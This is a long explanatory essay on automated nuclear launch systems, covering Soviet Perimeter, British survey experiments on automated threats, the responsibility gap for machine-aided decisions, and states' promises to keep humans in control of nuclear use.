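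Scholars disagree about whether nuclear threats work for anything beyond self-defence. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes both sides. Sceptics such as Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find little evidence that nuclear weapons help with other aims, while writers such as Matthew Kroenig think states can use them to coerce others. The sceptics cite the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

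In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way round the problem, the "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump, the other has no reason to believe it, since both would die. But a climber who moves closer to the edge makes a fall more likely, and the other may give in to end the danger. Brinkmanship means pressing an opponent in this way, by raising a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls.

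The game of chicken illustrates a more drastic method. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to, provided they saw it happen.

States can make a nuclear threat somewhat more credible by putting missiles on high alert, letting junior commanders launch them, or making the threat publicly so that backing down would be embarrassing. But somebody still has to choose to fire. In 1960, Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described a machine that would remove that choice. A computer would set off enough hydrogen bombs to cover the world in fallout once it received a signal that an enemy had attacked. Kahn accepted that some planners might find this "doomsday machine" a highly credible threat, but he did not recommend building one. A single mistaken signal would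 cause a catastrophe, because nobody could step back from the edge as Schelling's climber can.

### How much risk is worth taking?

A small model shows what each side stands to gain. Suppose the target of a threat gains 1 by defying it if no war follows, loses 99 if war does follow, and gets 0 by giving in. If *p* is the chance that defiance leads to war, then defying is worth, on average:

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 99 = 1 − 100*p*

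This is negative once *p* exceeds 1 per cent, so the target should then give in. The threatener doesn't have to persuade the target that war is likely.

If the threatener has the same stakes, it gains 1 if the target gives in and loses 99 in a war. Without automation, the target in this example assumes the leader is bluffing and defies the threat, so the threatener gains nothing. Automation makes the target give in, but it also creates a chance, *q*, that the system launches without provocation. Automating is then worth 1 − 100*q* on average, so the threatener gains only if *q* is below 1 per cent.

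A system that stayed on for years would have trouble meeting that condition. If the chance of an unprovoked launch were 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk would pass 1 per cent after about ten years and reach about 2 per cent after 20. By then the expected loss would be about twice the gain.

A system that is on only during a two-week crisis would carry a much lower risk, about 0.004 per cent at the same error rate. Even if the crisis made a mistake 100 times as likely, the risk would be about 0.4 per cent. A leader could therefore be tempted to use such a system briefly, but these estimates depend on an error rate that engineers could not measure beforehand. The model also leaves out other countries, which would suffer in the war without having had any say in the threat.

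The danger of an unprovoked launch also weakens the threat. If the system has a probability *q* of firing even when the target obeys, obeying is worth −99*q* instead of 0, and the target should give in only if *p*, the probability of a launch after defiance, is at least about one percentage point higher than *q*. The threat depends on the extra risk that comes from defiance, so a machine that is equally dangerous whatever the target does gives it no reason to obey, though it may give it a reason to settle the dispute quickly so that the other side switches the machine off.

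### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet system Perimeter, which many writers call Dead Hand, was meant to order retaliation if an American attack killed the Soviet leaders or cut them off. In the version that Schwartz and Horowitz and Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* describe, it worked as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on, which gave permission in advance for a launch.
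2. Sensors monitored radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link worked, the leaders kept the decision. If it was dead, the system transferred launch authority to officers in a protected bunker.
5. Those officers could fire a few command rockets.
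6. The rockets flew across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

In this version, machines determined whether an attack had happened and whether the leaders could still be reached, with no human in the loop. The officers in the bunker still had to decide whether to fire the rockets.

### Did anyone have to press the button?

Former Soviet officials gave conflicting answers in interviews with Americans after the Cold War, which Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) compiled for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. In December 1992, Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets. "There was no need for anyone to push a button," he said. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set off the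 system, Korobushin replied that it was not on and would be activated only in a crisis.

Nine months later, Viktor Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger but that it "was never realized". Two of Surikov's superiors had approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of a trusted general. Surikov said this general was Korobushin.

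A third official, General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said the military had explored automatic triggers but stopped developing them because they were "too dangerous and unreliable". Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, question whether the automatic version ever became operational, but note that some writers, including Bruce Blair, think it did.

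The accounts would be partly consistent if the Soviet Union had deployed the command rockets without the automatic trigger. Korobushin was in a position to know, but he had a reason to make the deterrent sound unstoppable to an American. Surikov had less to gain by saying that his own design had failed, though he may not have known about every later decision. Both records are summaries based on notes and may omit some qualifications. The evidence slightly favours the view that the system left the last step to people.

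Even Korobushin's version needed someone to switch it on. That sets it apart from a doomsday machine that runs permanently, and from the system that The Moscow Times (2020) described as launching missiles automatically.

### Why keep a deterrent secret?

The Soviet Union hid Perimeter from the United States, the country it was supposed to deter. An American planner who did not know about it could still have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. A speaker quoted in Daily Kos (2009) calls the secrecy a dangerous mistake for this reason. Similarly, throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken puts no pressure on the other driver if he cannot see it happen.

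The secrecy makes more sense if the system was also meant to affect the Soviet leaders' own behaviour. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, later explained that it gave the leaders an alternative to a hasty launch. They could respond to a doubtful warning by switching the system on and waiting, and this would work whether or not the Americans knew about it.

| Response to a doubtful warning | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
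|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | The missiles leave before American warheads land | The Soviet Union starts a nuclear war by mistake |
| Wait without Perimeter | The leaders may die before they can order retaliation | Nothing happens |
| Switch on Perimeter and wait | Officers in the bunker can order retaliation with the surviving missiles | The leaders can switch it off again |

Perimeter could supply a missing launch order, but it could not replace missiles destroyed in an attack. Surikov told Hines that well-informed Soviet leaders preferred to strike first because they doubted that their missiles, launch equipment and communications could survive an attack and still respond effectively. The Soviet Union had also spent heavily on the ability to launch early. According to Korobushin, an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site from Moscow, and leaders could take more than ten minutes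 to decide and still fire before the American warheads arrived. A Soviet leader with a doubtful warning therefore had the means either to wait or to fire, and there is no way to know which he would have chosen.

Waiting also brought a risk of inadvertent war. RAND lists Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three ways a nuclear war could start inadvertently. With officers in the bunker, such an accident would require several conditions at once: the system would have to be on, the sensors wrong, the link down, and the officers convinced by what they were shown. But some of these conditions could share a cause, such as a large earthquake that shook the sensors and cut the cables.

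Secrecy no longer limits Perimeter's value as a threat, and Russian politicians have mentioned it in public. In August 2025, Donald Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move after Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, referred online to the Dead Hand, another name for Perimeter. The remark got Trump's attention, but he responded with a threat of his own.

### Should the United States build one?

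Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their case, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike, so an attack could cripple American nuclear command before anybody ordered retaliation. An opponent who expected this might be tempted to strike first.

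The case for automating American retaliation after a nuclear attack is stronger than the case for automating a threat to seize territory, because most opponents would already consider such retaliation possible. If the system worked like Perimeter and waited for nuclear explosions on American soil, it would also have a much clearer trigger than a warning of incoming missiles. But waiting would not save American missile silos, and a system that fired on warning alone could launch because of a false alarm.

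Critics mostly reply that automating a nuclear launch would be more dangerous than the problem it is meant to solve. Training data would be as scarce as for other nuclear uses of AI, and an enemy might hack the system. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario of the wargames by Schneider and colleagues, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups that could hack the other side's nuclear command chose to launch a nuclear attack. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI could improve early warning and other parts of nuclear command, insist that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons because people can be held accountable for that decision.

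Suppose the chance of an attack that destroys US nuclear command is 0.05 per cent a year, and that a dead hand would deter every such attack but have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake. The system would then double the United States' annual risk of nuclear war. Lowther and McGiffin would need to show that it prevents more wars than it starts, but nobody can estimate either number with much confidence.

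Other ways to prepare for the loss of a leader, such as airborne command posts, pre-delegated launch authority and Britain's sealed letters, also carry risks. But with these, a person can still question whether the attack was real.

American officials do not seem to have taken up the idea. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that in 2021, when he proposed a promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions, people at the Department of Defense found it odd and asked why anyone would want to do that.

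### Testing the idea on the British public and MPs

No state has ever used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to see how people might respond.

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Everyone first read an ambiguous threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. In it, Putin warned NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft, and said that Russia's warning systems could detect such an attack.

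Participants then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries. People kept control of the launch in the non-automated version, while in the automated version Russia's AI would launch the weapon if its warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

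The table shows how the automated threat changed people's answers compared with the non-automated one:

| | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Text said a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
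| Perceived chance of mistaken use if NATO does not | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the non-automated threat. The text may have exaggerated the difference by stressing that a computer would have the final say, when a real system might include an override. For the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence about the computer's final say and the matching sentence about Putin. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the drop in support for defying it was no longer statistically significant.

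*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that credibility among the public rose by over 13 points, slightly more than the 12.3 in the paper. It refers to more than 1,000 British citizens, so the higher figure may come from the second study.

Making the nuclear threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 per cent after the ambiguous threat to 56 per cent after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they increased support for higher British defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly add to either effect.

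All participants read the ambiguous threat first, so some of the change might come from answering the same questions twice. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that such repetition seldom distorts results. The comparison between automated and non-automated threats avoids this problem in the public studies, because participants were randomly assigned to read one or the other.

### Why did MPs become more cautious?

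The study of MPs matters most for policy, and its results are the most puzzling. Each MP read both explicit threats, in random order. These are their average answers:

| | Ambiguous threat | Non-automated nuclear threat | Automated nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of mistaken nuclear use if it does not | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |
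| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

MPs did not find the automated threat more believable, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it. With 117 participants, that is a net change of about ten or eleven people. Schwartz and Horowitz calculate that if automation made no difference, a result this large would occur about 1 per cent of the time, or about 4 per cent when answers are measured on the full 7-point scale. This is reasonable evidence of an effect, but its size cannot be established from one small survey.

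Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. This added uncertainty about a possible catastrophe may have led some to prefer the safer course. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that pointing to an unprecedented machine would make it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down.

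Ordinary risk calculation isn't enough to support the first explanation, because a 39 per cent chance of nuclear use has the same expected harm however confident the person giving the estimate is. MPs would also have to dislike uncertainty for its own sake, or expect an automated attack to be worse. The second is plausible because the survey asked about the use of at least one nuclear weapon. An MP could think both threats equally likely to lead to a first strike, but fear that the machine would be harder to stop afterwards. The survey did not ask about this fear, or about how sure MPs were of their estimates.

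The explanation about voters would be easier to test. Researchers could tell some MPs that the government would announce the automated threat and others that the threat would stay secret. If automation reduced support for defiance only when the public knew about the threat, political cover would be the more likely cause.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a risk of accidents may help the threatener, because people who fear a mistaken launch may be more willing to back down. But in the small model, a target should care about how much risk defiance adds, and neither the MPs' estimates nor the first public study gives a calculating target more reason to obey an automated threat. On average, the MPs estimated that crossing the line added about 12 points to the chance of nuclear use with the non-automated threat and 11 with the automated one. In the first public study, automation raised the perceived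 danger of obeying by slightly more than the perceived danger of defying.

This may also help explain why most MPs' answers leaned towards defiance, although they put the chance of nuclear use far above the model's 1 per cent threshold. They thought there was a substantial chance of nuclear use even if NATO obeyed. Abandoning Estonia would also be a much greater loss to Britain than the value of 1 used in the model, and a single nuclear strike might do less harm than an all-out war.

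The difference between MPs and the public is harder to explain. The milder wording can't be the whole reason, since automation still made the threat more credible in the second public study, which used the same wording. Schwartz and Horowitz think MPs may have more faith in deterrence and in the tests a state would run before using such a system.

### Proving that the system is on

Participants in the experiments read that Russia's automated system was real and active. A real government would have to convince its opponent of this, which is the hardest part of making an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a government would be very unlikely to share the software's source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. The government would also have a reason to lie, because a successful bluff would bring the benefits of automation without the danger of an accidental launch.

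Even proof that a machine would carry out a nuclear threat might not make the threat fully credible. The scenario given to MPs said that Russia's AI would launch if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Taken literally, this meant the chance of nuclear use should have been close to 100 per cent unless the sensors failed, but MPs put it at 39 per cent. They may have doubted the intelligence or assumed that Putin could stop the machine at the last moment.

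A government could make its claim to have automated a nuclear threat more believable by announcing the system publicly, which would make backing down more embarrassing, or by letting foreign spies find evidence of it. Schwartz and Horowitz think opponents would be more likely to believe a leader who was losing a war and ready to gamble, or an autocrat known to distrust his generals. A government that had told the truth about automation before would also be more credible than one that had been caught bluffing.

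They add that the target does not have to be certain. In the small model, a target that saw a 5 per cent chance that the system was real and would fire should give in. But that would make bluffing very easy, and a government known to yield to such claims could expect more of them. If avoiding future demands made defiance worth 20 instead of 1, the target would give in only when the chance of war passed about 17 per cent.

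An off switch makes an automated threat less credible, because the opponent can hope that the leader will use it before the missiles leave, just as a leader without automation might decide not to fire. Proof that the system was on yesterday would not remove this doubt, because someone could have switched it off since. But without an off switch, the leader could not stop the system after a false alarm or once the opponent had agreed to terms. If both sides automate without one, a crisis could reach a point where neither government can back down.

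Schwartz and Horowitz think that most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch, but that the option is more tempting for a state that fears a strike on its leadership, expects to lose a conventional war quickly, or is already losing one. They advise nuclear states to strengthen their second-strike forces and NATO to rehearse its response to an automated threat. They also suggest that a state threatened this way could declare clearly in advance that it will not back down. This would also be an attempt at commitment, and it would carry the same danger if the state making the threat did not believe it.

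## Who is responsible for a decision that a machine helped to make?

A leader who automates retaliation gives up the decision to fire. If the system then fires by mistake, that leader could claim that nobody decided to start the war. A president who ordered a strike because of a machine's false warning might make a similar excuse. Whether either excuse works depends on what "responsible" means, and people use the word in at least four ways:

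- Causal responsibility means that a person or thing contributed to the outcome. A broken sensor can be causally responsible for a war.
- Moral responsibility means that others can fairly blame or praise a person, which normally requires some control over events and some knowledge of the risks.
- Legal responsibility means that a court can punish a person, or make a person or a state pay, under an existing rule.
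- Political responsibility means that voters or a legislature can demand an explanation from people in office and remove them, even for a mistake that someone else made.

### Three invented cases

The first case is a false warning. Software reports with 98 per cent confidence that Russia has launched 200 missiles, when Russia has launched none. The president has seven minutes to decide and orders a strike that kills millions of people.

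In the second case, software correctly reports five missiles, but the duty officer thinks five are too few for a real attack and reports a false alarm. The missiles destroy Washington before anyone reaches the president.

In the third case, an automatic launch, a government switches on a retaliation system during a crisis, with no officers in a bunker to make the final decision. An earthquake shakes the sensors and cuts the communication lines to the leadership, and the system fires.

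| Responsibility | False warning | Dismissed warning | Automatic launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The software, the officers who passed the warning on, the president and the crews | The attacker and the duty officer | The earthquake, the designers and the leaders who switched the system on |
| Moral | Depends on what the president knew and could have checked | Depends on what the officer checked | Mainly the leaders who switched it on |
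| Legal | The president, if the strike was a crime | The officer, under military law at home | Unclear, because nobody ordered that launch |
| Political | The president | The government that ran the warning system | The government that built and used the system |

The officer who dismissed the warning of five missiles used one of the reasons Petrov gave for doubting the Soviet computer in 1983. Two officers who have the same evidence and make the same checks deserve the same moral judgement, even if one turns out to be right and the other loses a city. An inquiry therefore has to ask what the officer knew at the time.

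### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is morally responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued for this in roughly five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. The manual for an ordinary machine gives its operator control by describing what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
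3. The makers of a learning machine cannot fully predict its behaviour, because it comes from examples or experience, and they often can't inspect what the machine has learned.
4. The operator can't correct the machine if it has information the operator lacks, or works too fast to follow.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control to be fairly held responsible for some of what the machine does.

Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, so it would have to face the gap.

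Matthias gives the example of a program that learns to recognise lung cancer in images of cells, for use where there is no senior pathologist. Its designers make it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accept more wrong diagnoses of healthy people in return. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a wrong diagnosis if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. Designers of a missile warning system make the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

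Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. His starting premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe at least that much to the people killed and their families. He then rules out each candidate:

- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it may also make choices that they could not predict.
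- The commanding officer sent the aircraft into battle, but if it really chooses its own targets, the officer did not control that choice.
- The aircraft cannot be punished, because punishment requires suffering of a kind that could make other people feel sympathy or remorse. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too young to be blamed for their decisions, which their commanders don't fully control.

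Sparrow's argument covers fewer nuclear systems than it first appears to. He accepts that officers who fire artillery are responsible for shells that land off target, and he allows that a merely unpredictable weapon may be similar enough to artillery for the same to hold. Software that mistakes sunlight for a missile is unpredictable in this way, but its mistake is not a decision to start a war.

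Automatic launch leaves little doubt about who is responsible, though it may be the most frightening of the three cases. A system like Perimeter can follow fixed rules that its engineers understand, and the leaders who switch it on know that nobody will be able to question its conclusion. Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine gives a false warning. Sparrow describes a similar case, in which a fighter pilot relies on AI to label aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the label is wrong. A president acting on a false warning would be even further from the sensor data than that pilot.

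Sparrow's first premise also counts against nuclear weapons under human control. He thinks weapons of mass destruction are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who in particular dies. By that standard, human control over the launch would not be enough to justify a strike on a city.

### Who chose the risk?

A natural objection to the responsibility gap is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not control the harm that followed. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but could have decided not to drive. With a nuclear warning system, several groups make choices of this kind:

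- Designers choose the training data and how readily the software raises an alarm.
- Buyers decide whether the tests were good enough and whether to pay for an independent check.
- Leaders decide whether to switch a system on, and whether anyone may launch before the radars confirm an attack.
- Officers and presidents decide how far to rely on a warning in the time they have.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke disagrees with Sparrow and argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. This argument fits nuclear forces well because they keep unusually clear records of who may give which orders.

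Matthias anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a dangerous machine without a proper warning, but treated that as separate from responsibility for a particular accident. He also thought statistics did not solve the problem, since knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a given lift will. But leaders can be responsible for taking a risk without being certain of the outcome. A government that knowingly accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistaken launch each year has chosen that risk for everyone the missiles might kill.

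The objection is convincing about who should answer for a disaster, but less so about how much blame each of them deserves. Suppose five offices examine a warning system in turn, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a serious fault. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 10 billion. If the last four trust the first instead of checking for themselves, the chance is 1 in 100, and each of the four can say that it relied on a check by a competent office. If the fault then leads to millions of deaths, perhaps nobody has done anything bad enough to deserve blame on that scale.

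Large organisations had trouble assigning responsibility for decisions long before AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that it becomes harder to say who was responsible as a system becomes more complex. Learned software makes this harder still if the offices that handle a decision later have no practical way to repeat the first office's check.

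### What the law of war could reach

Command responsibility is a doctrine in the law of armed conflict that makes superiors criminally responsible for crimes by their subordinates. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets out one version for military commanders. A prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the forces that committed a crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

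The doctrine of command responsibility could apply to a general who knew that subordinates were about to carry out an unlawful strike and did nothing. It does not fit the automatic launch well, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. Prosecutors could instead charge the leaders for switching the system on. But the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and leaders who thought an accident very unlikely neither intended nor expected one. The law may therefore not cover this case, even though the leaders' moral responsibility is fairly clear.

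The president in the false-warning case gave an order, so a court would not need to rely on command responsibility and would ask whether the strike was a crime. The machine's error would explain why the president believed the country was under attack, but that belief is only a partial defence, because the rules that protect civilians also bind states that have actually been attacked. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. It could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, in which a state's survival was at stake. A president who believed a false warning would claim to have been in that position.

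Dismissing the warning would probably not be a war crime, because the officer made a mistake that harmed their own country. A court martial could still try an American officer for dereliction of duty.

It would be hard to convict anyone for a nuclear decision that a machine helped to make. Only two of the nine nuclear states, Britain and France, belong to the International Criminal Court, and a large nuclear war might leave few courts working. International law can require a state to pay for wrongful acts by its armed forces without proof that a particular person is guilty. Although this doesn't punish anyone, it suits accidents with machines better than criminal law does.

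### When blame lands on the nearest person

Investigators and the public may also find someone to blame too easily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator can be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

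At the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators had no direct reading of one important water level and had to infer it from the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started it.

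Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot had handed control to the pilots less than four and a half minutes before the crash. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model. Elish points out that regulators counted an autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so a crash after such a handover could only be counted as the pilot's failure.

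A nuclear command could put an officer in the same position if it counted its warning software as successful whenever an alert reached the officer with, say, three minutes left to decide.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Investigators had spent months on the accidents before the public learned of them, the technicians had no way to see the fault, and the machine had clearly failed to do what its designers intended. Operators seem more likely to be blamed unfairly if an accident becomes public at once, if they had some sign of trouble, and if the equipment worked as designed.

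Some cases involving warning officers fit this pattern. After the false alarm of November 1979, early press reports blamed a technician, although nobody could explain how the simulated attack had reached the live screens. Petrov's case fits only partly. His superiors reprimanded him over his log even though the satellites were at fault, but he had a real choice about what to report.

The officer who dismissed five real missiles also had a choice, and the software was right, so some blame might be fair. Blame would be less fair if years of false alarms had taught the officer to distrust the software. Elish's description would best fit an officer whose job is to approve recommendations without the time or data to check them.

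American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and Elish argues that this stayed the same while much of the control moved to computers. A president could be in a similar position. Officials promise that the president will always decide on nuclear use, and General Cotton said in 2025 testimony, quoted by Shanahan, that AI would remain subordinate to "the authority and accountability vested in humans." Such a promise makes the president answerable for the decision but does not give the president control over it. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are told.

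A president is only partly comparable to a pilot or duty officer, because a president has years in office to ask how the warning system works and to demand changes, while a duty officer has to use whatever the command has bought.

### Are nuclear crews already parts of a machine?

Replacing launch crews with a machine would seem to change little if crews only do as they are told. Commanders have long discouraged crews from using their own judgement. In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), Bruce Blair says his training as a launch officer conditioned him "almost like a Pavlovian dog."

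The two-person rule protects against a rogue officer or a forged message, but it does not require crews to judge whether a genuine order should have been given. In the procedure that Radiolab describes, two officers each decode the order, compare their results aloud, and must turn their keys at the same moment. In the 1970s both also carried pistols, partly in case the other tried to launch alone.

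In 1973, Major Harold Hering, a former rescue pilot training to launch missiles, asked an instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* notes that Richard Nixon was deeply depressed about the Watergate scandal at the time.

Hering told Radiolab that the instructor asked him to put the question in writing. He wrote that without an answer he would turn the key with "a conflict of conscience." The Air Force took him out of training about six days before he was due to graduate. His superiors told him he had no need to know and should have more faith in the country's leaders. He lost his security clearance and a promotion, and after his appeals failed, the Air Force ordered him to retire.

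The commander of Strategic Air Command gave a different account. He wrote that Hering repeatedly promised to turn the key but added a condition each time, such as that he must believe the order was legal or a launch was morally necessary. Hering denies saying this. He told Radiolab that he had only wanted to know that there was some check on the president.

Hering's superiors had a reason to worry about even a small doubt. Sonya McMullen, a former launch officer, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if an opponent doesn't believe the United States will respond. If each crew decided for itself whether a launch was justified, an attacker might hope that many would refuse. But Hering had asked who checks the president, and the Air Force could have answered that without letting crews make that judgement.

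Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) puts the problem as "Who authenticates the authenticator?", and there may have been no reassuring answer. The historian Alex Wellerstein looked for one in *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (2017). He found that orders go from the president to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and then to the forces, and that the defence secretary has no veto. Air Force doctrine from 2015 states that the decision to use nuclear weapons "will always be a political decision and not a military one." The military continually evaluates the reliability of people who handle the weapons, but as far as Wellerstein can tell, nobody does the same for the president.

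William Perry, a former defence secretary, thought a senior officer might in practice try to disobey but could face a court martial. Wellerstein expects the military to find some way to avoid carrying out an obviously insane order, but he is much less confident that it would stop a merely rash one.

The objection that crews are already parts of a machine is therefore strong when applied to moral judgement but weak when applied to authentication. A crew of two independently checks whether an order is genuine, and replacing them would remove that check. Because crews leave the judgement to the president, the earlier steps matter more. The president depends on the warning officers, who may depend on software, so it is possible that nobody in that chain has examined the evidence for the whole decision.

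Hering worried about a president who had lost his judgement. In the false-warning case, the president is sane and the order is authentic, so the check Hering asked for would not stop the launch.

### Does expected blame change what officers do?

People who expect to be blamed may choose the option that is easiest to defend. A warning officer might therefore follow the machine or pass every alarm to superiors.

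Suppose superiors would blame an officer 1,000 times as much for missing a real attack as for reporting a false alarm. An officer who wanted only to avoid blame would then report any warning with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. Suppose also that the software advises dismissing the warning, and that an officer who follows this advice would get only a tenth of the blame for missing an attack. The officer would then report the warning only if its chance of being real was more than about 1 in 100. If they still thought the chance was 1 in 200 after considering the advice, they would not report the warning, although they would have done so if they faced the full blame.

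Passing alarms upwards does little harm when it leads only to a conference call among duty officers. It is more dangerous if doubtful warnings take up the few minutes the president has to decide, or if each official assumes that someone more senior will check each warning.

Historical cases give mixed evidence about how fear of blame affects officers. KGB officers in London reported signs of war that they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for such signs. But in October 1979, American officers decided not to wake senior officials about a possible missile off Oregon, although the rules called for waking them, and Petrov also declined to report an attack. Hering's removal showed other trainees that they could be removed for asking a question, but there is no record of how many kept quiet as a result. None of these cases shows whether people acted out of fear of blame or for other reasons,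 such as loyalty, caution or an honest reading of the evidence.

In a simulated flight experiment published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 2000, people who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias than people who did not. This suggests that accountability can make people check a machine more carefully. But the participants had no strong reason to prefer one kind of mistake to another, while a warning officer might expect far more blame for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm.

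A command could reduce the pressure on officers to make whichever decision is easiest to excuse by judging them on the checks they made and the reasons they gave, whatever the outcome. To do that fairly, it would need a record of what each officer saw and when. Software could keep that record automatically, so that officers could check the sensors instead of writing a log.

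## What would human control over nuclear use require?

People can fairly be held responsible for a nuclear decision only if they had some control over it. Seven of the nine nuclear states have said that humans will keep that control. But as Su and colleagues found, states have not fully explained which actions humans must control, so the value of each promise depends heavily on its wording.

### What states have promised

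In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ..." on nuclear use. They made the promise at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five states as nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, quotes this promise and most of those that followed.

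A US official then publicly asked China and Russia to match the allies' promise, according to The News' *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a promise, call it a valuable first step. The Biden-Xi statement is narrower than the allies' promise because it covers only the decision.

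| Statement | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order | Warning, analysis and options |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered if "critical" |
| United States and China, 2024 | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Left to the president | Requires "positive human actions" | Not mentioned |
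| India, February 2026 | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
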